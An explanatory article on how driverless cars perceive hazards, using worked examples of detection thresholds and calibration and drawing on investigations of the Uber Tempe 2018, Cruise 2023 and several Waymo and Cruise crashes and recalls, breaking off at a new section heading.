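# Driverless cars' failures to perceive hazards, and whether those errors are being corrected

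## How does a driverless car perceive the road, and what counts as a perception failure?

An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, drives a driverless car with no person at the wheel. Its first task is perception, turning data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the objects, surfaces and traffic signals around the car. Every later decision depends on that list. A perception failure is an error in the list. People tend to use the term whenever a driverless car hits something or drives where it should not, but sometimes the list was correct and the fault arose in the software that forecasts what other road users will do, or in the software that chooses the car's path.

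### Which cars count as driverless, and how many there are

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat watches the road the whole time and remains the driver. At Level 3, the car takes over the driving in certain conditions, and a person has to be ready to take it back. At Level 4, the car drives without human intervention inside set areas and conditions. About half of the new cars in the world had Level 2 automation in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Brand names don't reliably indicate the level, since Tesla sells private cars with a supervised system called Full Self-Driving and also runs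 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

A Level 4 car's operational design domain is the set of areas and conditions its makers designed it for, defined by roads, speeds, weather and hours. The domain can shrink as well as grow. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped carrying passengers on freeways in November 2026 after a California ban. Its service on city streets continued.

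Waymo has the largest driverless service in the United States. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put its fleet at 4,488 vehicles. It operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Using state data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September and found that nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

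The size of Tesla's service is harder to determine. On 17 November 2026 the Texas register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles for driverless operation and 1,321 of Waymo's, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* explains that every Tesla robotaxi in California still has a safety driver, who watches the system and can take over. The same article puts the fleet of Zoox, a smaller rival with purpose-built cars, at about 100 vehicles. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total includes supervised driving.

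The main robotaxi companies in China are Baidu and Pony AI. Baidu (2026) reported that its Apollo Go service drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (roughly 21 million miles) in the third quarter and was present in 30 cities, some of them only test sites. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. World totals deserve some caution. The market research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025, according to ITWeb's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*, but its definition includes cars with a safety driver aboard. Dnews reports roughly 8,000, but the figures above for Waymo, Tesla in Texas, Pony AI and Zoox add up to 8,863, even without Baidu.

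### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at night, 60 metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 40 miles an hour. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the car's software is a sequence of separate modules, each working on the output of the one before.

A driverless car's cameras record light, so at night their images are mostly dark, with a paler shape where the headlights reach. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, producing a cloud of points with a distance for each, in which a pedestrian is a small upright cluster. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it gives only a coarse outline. The signals from all three sensors consist of brightness values, distances and speeds, with nothing labelled as a pedestrian.

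Detection is the step that marks part of this data as an object. Its output is usually either bounding boxes or an occupancy grid (*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). A bounding box encloses one object and has a position and a size. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates how likely each cell is to be occupied. The grid has the advantage that it can show a cell as occupied before the software has identified what is there.

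Classification then assigns the object to a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle. Tracking links detections over time, so that the box now and the box a tenth of a second ago count as the same person. This gives the system the pedestrian's speed, direction and past path. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) identifies the past path as the input to the next module in systems that work with objects.

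That next module is prediction, which estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. *MoDitector* (2025) formally defines the module as taking the set of objects detected at a given moment and returning a set of future trajectories, one per object. If perception detects only twelve of thirteen objects, prediction returns twelve trajectories, and no later module can supply the missing one.

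The planning module uses the predicted paths, the car's position and the map to choose where the car will go and how fast. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides this work into choosing a route to the destination, choosing a behaviour (here, whether to yield to the pedestrian or carry on) and choosing an exact motion. Because the pedestrian's next move is never certain, the choice of behaviour often uses probabilistic models that compare possible actions across several ways the scene might develop. The control module then turns the chosen motion into steering, throttle and brake commands.

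The car also carries a stored map, which the company's vehicles made on earlier drives. A localisation step matches live sensor readings to the map to find the car's position. The map also supplies details that are hard to detect in the dark, such as the line of the kerb or a marked crossing ahead, and the prediction module can use the crossing as a reason to expect someone to walk. But the map can be out of date. At roadworks, the stored lanes may not match the real ones, and the software then needs a rule for which to follow. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes this problem. Other systems build the map as they drive, which avoids outdated lanes but adds another task that perception can get wrong.

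Timing matters at every stage. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres every second. If it takes half a second from first detection for the brakes to take hold, and the car then brakes hard on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop. If the system first reports a pedestrian at 60 metres, the car can stop with room to spare. If it first reports the pedestrian at 25 metres, the car is still doing about 22 miles an hour when it reaches them. A log of that drive would record a successful detection, even though it came too late for the car to stop.

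Not every driverless car has these separate modules. Widely used open platforms such as Autoware and Apollo keep detection, tracking and prediction apart, but *To New Beginnings* (2025) surveys designs that merge two or all three of them, and "end-to-end" systems learn to map raw sensor data straight to a planned path. These alternatives are partly meant to avoid the accumulation of errors from one module to the next. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists these compounding errors among the weaknesses of the modular design, along with information bottlenecks. Each module passes on only a summary, so later modules can't use whatever it leaves out. However, separate modules are easier to debug because an engineer can inspect what passed between them.

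### Missed objects and false alarms

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, say between 0 and 1, and the system treats the object as real if the score is above a threshold that engineers set. A higher threshold reduces false detections but makes the system miss more real objects.

The numbers in this example are invented. Over a long stretch of night driving, a car meets 1,000 real hazards in its path and 100,000 harmless things that look a little like hazards, such as steam from a grating, a plastic bag, or a reflection on wet tarmac. Both columns use the same detector, and for simplicity the car brakes for everything that scores above the threshold.

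| | Threshold at 0.9 | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards detected | 970 | 996 |
| Real hazards missed | 30 | 4 |
| Needless braking | 50 | 900 |
| Needless braking as a share of all braking | 5% | 47% |

Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate from 97.0% to 99.6%, so the car responds to 26 more hazards. It also adds 850 needless stops, about 33 for each extra hazard caught. At the lower setting, the detector is still right about more than 99% of harmless things, but there are so many of them that the 0.9% it gets wrong nearly equals the number of real hazards.

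Whether 33 needless stops are acceptable to avoid one hazard depends on where they happen. Nearly anyone would accept them on a quiet street at 20 miles an hour to avoid hitting a person, but on a fast road with a lorry close behind, braking hard for a plastic bag can itself cause a crash. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on these systems, lists sudden braking alongside collisions as a hazardous result of perception errors.

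Real systems are less crude than the example. They can check one sensor against another, slow down gently when the evidence is weak, or wait until a possible hazard has persisted for several frames before braking. But at 40 miles an hour, a car travels more than five metres while waiting for three extra frames at ten frames a second. A detector whose scores separate hazards from harmless things more cleanly can reduce both missed hazards and needless braking. A fall in needless braking proves little by itself, because a company can achieve it quickly by raising the threshold, so one also needs to know whether the number of missed hazards changed.

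### Four ways to fail the pedestrian

Because the modules have defined inputs and outputs, investigators can check them in order after a failure and look for the first wrong output. For the pedestrian at night, there are four main possibilities.

The system may never detect the pedestrian, either because the confidence score stays below the threshold or because the sensors return too little data to score. The planner then drives as if the lane were empty, which is the correct choice given its input.

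The system can also detect something and then misclassify it or lose track of it. It might classify a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, and the prediction module would then predict movement along the lane rather than across it. The tracker might also lose the person behind a parked van and start a new track when they reappear on the far side. The new track has no past positions, so the software briefly cannot tell which way the person is walking.

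The third possibility is that the car correctly recognises a person but wrongly predicts what they will do. For example, the car may locate a pedestrian accurately, label them correctly and track them without interruption, but its prediction module forecasts that they will stop at the centre line when they actually keep walking. Better sensors would not have helped much in this case.

Finally, the planner can give the pedestrian the wrong priority even when every earlier stage has worked correctly. *MoDitector* describes planning as searching for a path that meets safety constraints and serves driving goals such as reaching a destination or keeping to a lane. These aims often conflict, and a planner can resolve the conflict badly, for example by edging forward to keep its place in traffic when it should wait. A planner may also treat each cone in a row of detected traffic cones as a small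 obstacle to steer around, when the row means that the lane is closed.

Strictly speaking, only the missed pedestrian and the misclassified or lost one are perception failures. Engineers disagree about whether a wrong forecast also counts. *To New Beginnings* includes prediction in perception, while *SoK* puts trajectory forecasting under planning. In an end-to-end system, it may not be possible to separate the two kinds of failure cleanly, because the system may not produce a list of objects to inspect. The distinction is still worth making where the evidence allows it, because the remedies differ. A missed object calls for better sensors, better training data or a different detection threshold, while a wrong priority calls for changes to the planner.

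Perception failures are very hard to distinguish from planning failures by watching how the car drives. Understanding Robots gives a first-hand account of riding in a Zoox that drove up to a portable road sign blocking its lane, reversed for about 100 feet, and only then changed lanes. An experienced driver would have moved over earlier. The passenger could not tell whether the system had detected the sign late or had detected it in time and planned poorly.

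Official accounts, too, often leave unclear whether perception failed, because they describe what the car did. In Waymo's account of its November 2026 recall (discussed in a later section), as relayed by The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, its cars may enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. That could happen because the system didn't detect the cones, or because it detected them but the planner misjudged them. The company described its remedy as strengthening how the software "navigates" closed lanes, while Infobae wrote that Waymo would have to show that it had fixed the detection of roadworks.

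## Why does the software miss, misclassify or lose track of an object?

For a few crashes, investigators have published enough of the car's internal record to show which output went wrong first. In the three cases below, the car detected the person or object before the crash, but the software then misjudged its category, position or importance. Some of these errors stem from how a classifier learns.

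### A fixed list of categories

Engineers train a classifier on recorded drives in which people have marked each object and assigned it a category from a list written before training. The classifier learns which patterns of pixels or laser points go with each category, and it cannot return a category that isn't on the list. If the list consists of vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, the classifier must either label a mattress in the road as one of the three or score it too low to count as an object.

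In a common design, the network's last layer produces a raw score *z* for each category, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 2 for vehicle, 0 for pedestrian and −1 for bicyclist. Softmax converts these to 84%, 11% and 4%. An object that resembles nothing on the list might instead score −6, −8 and −9. Softmax again gives 84%, 11% and 4%, because only the differences between the raw scores affect the result. The software then classifies the object as a vehicle with fairly high confidence, even though it is a poor match for a vehicle and only a slightly worse match for the other two.

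Other detectors score each category separately, so all the scores can be low at once. This avoids the false confidence, but the mattress may then score below the threshold for every category and be left off the list of objects, so the detector misses it instead of misclassifying it.

Engineers can also add a catch-all category for unknown objects. This helps, but the network learns the category from the odd objects they happened to collect, and the next one may look different. The later modules also need a sensible rule for handling unknown objects. Uber's test car had a catch-all category in 2018, but its rule for unknown objects contributed to a death.

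### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its labels are right, so that about 90% of the detections scoring about 0.9 are correct. Engineers can check this by counting the correct detections at each score. If the detector isn't calibrated, a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the label is right.

Neural networks often fail this test because they are overconfident. Training pushes the score of the correct category towards 1. Once a network ranks the correct category first on nearly all its training examples, it can still improve its training result by widening the gaps between raw scores, which makes the final scores more extreme without improving the rankings.

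Engineers can make a simple correction by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, which they fit on data kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the score for "vehicle" drops from 84% to 63%. But "vehicle" still has the highest score, so if the object is a pedestrian, the software still mislabels it, though a planner that uses the score may make the car drive more cautiously.

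Calibration is also an average, so a detector can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident in the cases that matter most. In an invented example, a detector gives 10,000 objects a score of 0.95. Of these, 9,900 are familiar kinds of object, and it labels 9,455 of them correctly. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it labels only 45 correctly. Overall it is right 95% of the time, which matches its score, but it is wrong on more than half of the unfamiliar objects. Because every object has the same score, the planner can't use the score to separate the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones.

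### How a new label can erase an object's motion

A wrong label would matter less if the software could still determine which way the object was moving. Radar directly measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, so it helps little with someone walking across the car's path. The software has to estimate that person's sideways speed mainly by tracking, which means comparing their positions over time.

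The software needs several readings to estimate how an object is moving. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and the estimated centre of a lidar cluster can easily shift by that much when the laser hits an arm in one frame and a bicycle wheel in the next. A tracker smooths out such errors by using several past positions. If the software discards those positions, it has to start again from a single one, which doesn't show which way the object is moving.

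Discarding an object's motion history when its label changes can be justified, because vehicles and pedestrians move differently and assumptions made under the wrong label could distort the new forecast. But labels change most often for objects that are hard to classify, so the software also loses the record of how those objects were moving.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States but cannot regulate, obtained the car's data. This account follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

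The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. None of Uber's equipment reported a fault during the trip. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the label to assign the object a likely goal. For example, it normally predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

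| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
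| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never predicted that the woman would walk across the road. Until its last change of label, 1.2 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary again each time it relabelled her. When it kept a label long enough to use her motion, it combined that motion with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

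The software's first wrong output was therefore the label, which makes this a perception failure. The rule about history then passed the error on to prediction. Uber had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could have inferred such a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had continuously labelled her as a pedestrian. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

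The car had enough time to stop. When it first labelled her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away, judging by its recorded speeds. Even within the gentle braking limits Uber had set, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the software didn't warn her that the delay had started.

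When the second was up, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had designed it to do so only if braking within set limits would prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The limits were a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a build-up rate of 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would have taken about 8 miles an hour off the car's speed in the time available. The car lost about 4, mostly while slowing for a planned right turn, and hit her at 39 miles an hour.

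Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. That result comes from the manufacturer and assumes ideal sensors.

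The safety driver was the last safeguard. Records from the streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use. Video showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down six seconds before impact, and looked up one second before it.

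The driver could probably have seen the woman in time. In a test at the same hour four days later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 miles an hour could make out a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The investigators put the safety driver first among the causes, even though the software had failed for more than five seconds. They reasoned that an experimental system can be expected to fail, so the safety of a test depends on its backup. Uber had weakened that backup as well. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the video of its safety drivers. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers who had broken its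 phone policy. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, setting it at 20 metres per second cubed. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car and began monitoring the driver's attention in real time.

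In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is evidence that the changes dealt with the known sequence of errors, but Uber ran the test itself, on a scene its engineers had already studied. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, where false alarms are less dangerous and easier to avoid than on a 45-mile-an-hour road.

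### Detecting occupied space instead of objects

Uber's changes made the software less dependent on a stable label. Occupancy detection, the main technical approach to unfamiliar objects, needs no labels at all. It uses the occupancy grid described earlier, so a mattress counts as an obstacle even if it isn't one of the software's object categories.

With lidar, the basic method is geometric. If a laser pulse bounces back from 30 metres away, there is something at 30 metres, and the space along the beam before it is probably empty. The software updates each cell of the grid as readings arrive. If a reading implies a 70% chance that a cell is occupied, the odds are 7 to 3. If the software starts at even odds and three independent readings give this same result, it multiplies their odds together to get 343 to 27, which is a 93% chance. At ten readings a second, that takes about three-tenths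 of a second.

That calculation assumes that the sensor's readings are independent, which they may not be. If a reflection on wet tarmac produces a false reading once, it may well produce another a tenth of a second later, and the software will assign a high probability to an obstacle that isn't there. The software can also miss a real object that is moving. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 40-centimetre cell in less than three-tenths of a second, so she may leave it just as the evidence that she is there becomes strong.

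Newer systems use neural networks to estimate occupancy from cameras, lidar or both. Some also estimate a speed and direction for each occupied cell, so the software can forecast where an object is going even if it can't identify it. In Tempe, Uber's car detected something in the road for more than five seconds and at times marked it as unknown, so a report that the space was occupied would have added little. The software needed a reliable estimate that the object was moving towards the car's lane.

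A learned occupancy detector also depends on its training data. It doesn't have to classify an object, but it still has to recognise from the sensor readings that something solid is there. With cameras alone, a low object the same colour as the road may be hard to tell from the road surface, whether the software outputs occupied space or labelled objects.

Engineers commonly measure these systems by overlap, which is the number of cells correctly marked as occupied divided by that number plus the false alarms and misses. Every cell counts equally, so large objects affect the score most. If cells are cubes with 40-centimetre sides, a family car fills about 190 of them and a traffic cone about two. In a scene with 10,000 occupied cells, a system that misses the cone completely but gets everything else right still scores 99.98%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system detects small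 hazards, and separate tests on unfamiliar objects (discussed in a later section) are more informative.

Occupancy cannot replace classification either, because it does not distinguish a parked van from a waiting cyclist, who is likely to set off when the light changes. A car can use labels where they are reliable and occupancy as a check for whatever they miss. Cruise's cars had such a check in 2023, when one of them hit a pedestrian.

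### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and later gave California's utilities regulator a redacted version of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024).

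The Cruise car detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and at first it labelled her correctly and tracked her as she crossed its lane. She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but Cruise's software did not account for how a collision might affect its car's path. The Nissan struck her at about 22 miles an hour, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

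Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. She was by then on the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and probably few training examples showed a person in that position. The software last labelled her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The detection of occupied space ahead, which didn't require a label, triggered the brakes about 0.25 seconds before contact, but this cut the car's speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour. To avoid her, the software would have had to request braking by the time she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

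Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems a fair comparison for the first impact. But Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, which leaves about 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last useful moment to request braking. That is a long time for software, though very little for a person. Exponent counted the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

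The more serious failure came after the impact. The car's collision detection system chose a response partly according to which side of the car had been hit. It located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the pedestrian was lying almost entirely out of the lidar's view, and it could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The track was wrong, so the system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

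The software would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. After a pause of less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off with the pedestrian underneath and reached 7.7 miles an hour.

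Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The software finally stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and it treated this as a vehicle malfunction. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

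Exponent found that the root cause of the dragging was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, an error it traced to the inaccurate track. The map made the tracking failure worse, as did a planning rule that let the car move again while the software had the wrong position for the person it had just hit. The missing label did not cause the dragging, because Cruise's collision response treated every non-vehicle object as a possible pedestrian. That was a much safer default than Uber's assumption that an unknown object would stay still.

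Cruise did not make this sequence clear to regulators at first. Its leaders knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. At meetings that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems in some meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024).

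In November, Cruise issued a safety recall, formally notifying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a defect and its remedy. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) identified the collision detection system as the faulty component and covered 950 cars. NHTSA quoted the company as saying the problem could recur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Krisher (2023) reported that cars with the new software would remain stationary in similar cases.

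That remedy prevents dragging by keeping the car still, but it does not by itself improve the tracking of someone who has fallen too low for the lidar. It also had little use on the road. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The company installed the update in its supervised test cars, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, but later paused those too.

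### Phoenix, May 2024

Cruise's software had the wrong position for a pedestrian. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. No one was injured. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) describes the poles along the alley as standing at street level, within yellow lines.

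The car had registered the pole, but its perception system had assigned it a low "damage score", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). The company does not define the term, but it presumably refers to an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A driverless car needs some such estimate because steam and drifting leaves can also register as occupied space, and a car that refused to drive through them would keep stopping. But if the score for a solid pole is too low, the planner is less likely to steer around it.

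According to Waymo, the low score could lead to a collision only under certain conditions. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would avoid. It also had to stand within the road as the map defined it, with no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, so a car that keeps to the road stays clear of them whatever their score, which may be why the error went unnoticed. The recall covered software and maps dating back to March 2022.

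The software detected an object but misjudged how much it mattered, and the map lacked the boundary that would have kept the car away from it. This was a perception failure, but it does not fit into a simple list of categories.

Waymo corrected the low damage score with a software update, as The Robot Report explained, and added the alley's missing road edge to its map. It updated the software in all 672 affected vehicles between 29 May and 3 June, and they were all using the revised map by 6 June, four days before the company filed the recall. The map correction is easier to verify, but it protects cars only where Waymo has mapped the road correctly.

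How far the software correction extends is less clear, because Waymo didn't fill in the recall form's field for the cause of the defect. If the low score came from a narrow error in how the software handled poles, raising the score may have solved the problem. If the software had been trained on too few examples of rigid objects standing in a roadway, it could still give other thin or unusual obstacles scores that are too low. Waymo's cars have also hit chains and gates (discussed in a later section).

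## Why do some road situations defeat a car that has detected everything in them?

In the Phoenix alley, Waymo's software detected the pole but misjudged its importance. Software can also identify every object correctly and still cause a crash because it misjudges how one moves or misinterprets several in combination. Waymo and Cruise traced crashes in 2023 to this kind of error. Two crashes in 2026 are less clear examples, because something blocked the car's view shortly before impact.

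### A pickup that stayed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup through Phoenix. The truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup trailed at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both cars were moving at nearly the same speed as the pickup, and neither collision injured anyone.

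Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion.

Prediction software relies on motion models, which are assumptions about how each kind of object can move. For a vehicle under tow, the natural assumption is that it follows the truck. Let φ be the angle between the towed vehicle and the direction of travel, *v* the speed, *L* the distance from the hitch to the wheels on the road, and δ the angle at which those wheels are turned. On a straight road,

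$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \frac{v}{L}\left(\tan\delta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\varphi\right)$$

When the wheels point straight, δ is zero and the angle φ shrinks. If *L* is four metres, a vehicle that starts 20 degrees out of line is within 3 degrees of straight after travelling eight metres, which takes less than a second at 25 miles an hour.

But a pickup steers with its front wheels, and because this one faced backwards, those wheels were at the back, rolling on the road. Waymo reported in its filing that the rearmost axle had a "significant steer angle". If the wheels are turned by 15 degrees, the equation balances when the pickup sits at 15 degrees to the road, and it stays at that angle while the tow truck drives straight. The far end of a 5.5-metre pickup then sticks out about 1.4 metres to one side.

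Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted for the pickup. The software may have wrongly predicted that the pickup was about to swing in behind the truck, which would have cleared the car's lane.

The car probably had evidence against that forecast. It closed on the pickup slowly, so it had time to record the pickup holding the same angle and position in the lane. Extending the pickup's past path would have predicted its motion correctly. That method fails when a vehicle is about to do something new, such as turn, so the software also needs motion models.

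Engineers can run several models at once and give more weight to whichever best fits the vehicle's recent movement. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 that the pickup will swing into line, and each new reading is three times as likely if the pickup is stuck at an angle as if it is swinging into line. If the readings are independent, five of them bring the odds to about 5 to 2 in favour of "stuck", and ten bring them to about 600 to 1. At ten readings a second, that takes one second. But if the engineers didn't include a model for "stuck at an angle", the software can't choose it, however strong the evidence, just as a classifier can't return a category that isn't on its list.

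Better sensors would therefore have made little difference. Waymo responded with a software update, which it began installing nine days after the collisions and finished installing on 12 January 2024. In February, after several discussions with NHTSA, it filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles.

Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, which is probably true, but a second collision followed within minutes. Human drivers make varied mistakes, but cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one misjudges a tow truck, the next one along is likely to misjudge it too.

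### A bus that bends in the middle

Nine months earlier, on 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco ahead of a driverless Cruise car. The car detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and hit the back of it at about 10 miles an hour, according to The Robot Report. Autoblog (2023) reported moderate damage to the front of the car and no injuries.

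Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had based its forecast on the expected behaviour of the hidden front section. The software wrongly determined that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow.

Trackers commonly keep a hidden object, such as a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, on their list of detected objects for a while and estimate its position. The simplest method is to assume that the object has kept its last known speed. The estimate gets worse with time, because the object may have slowed or turned.

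For the bus, the car had a much better source of information in the rear section, which was in plain view and slowing down. The two sections are joined and have to travel at nearly the same speed, so the front section was slowing down too. The software should have used the visible section to correct its estimate of the hidden one, but instead it used that estimate to predict how the visible section would move.

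In this situation, an extra half-second of delay can cause a collision. In an invented example, a car follows a bus at 20 miles an hour with a gap of eight metres, and the bus starts braking at 2 metres per second squared. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it starts braking two seconds after the bus does, it avoids the bus with more than two metres to spare. If it starts two and a half seconds after, it hits the bus.

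Cruise's software had recognised that the bus could bend but used that information incorrectly. Cruise had introduced the faulty part of the software on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. A simpler program that treated the rear section as an ordinary bus would probably have braked in time. A more detailed motion model can handle more situations, but it relies on more assumptions that can be wrong.

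The error could occur only if the car saw both sections of the bus, lost sight of the front one completely, and then had the bus slow down close ahead, all within a few seconds. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that a repeat was extremely unlikely even in very similar conditions, but that the software's performance was still "not good enough", according to IoT World Today's *GM’s Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Taxis, Updates Software After Crash*. Cruise updated all 300 affected cars within two days. Although no sensor on the car could have seen through the rear section, the software didn't need a view of the front to detect that the bus was slowing.

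### An officer hidden by passing traffic

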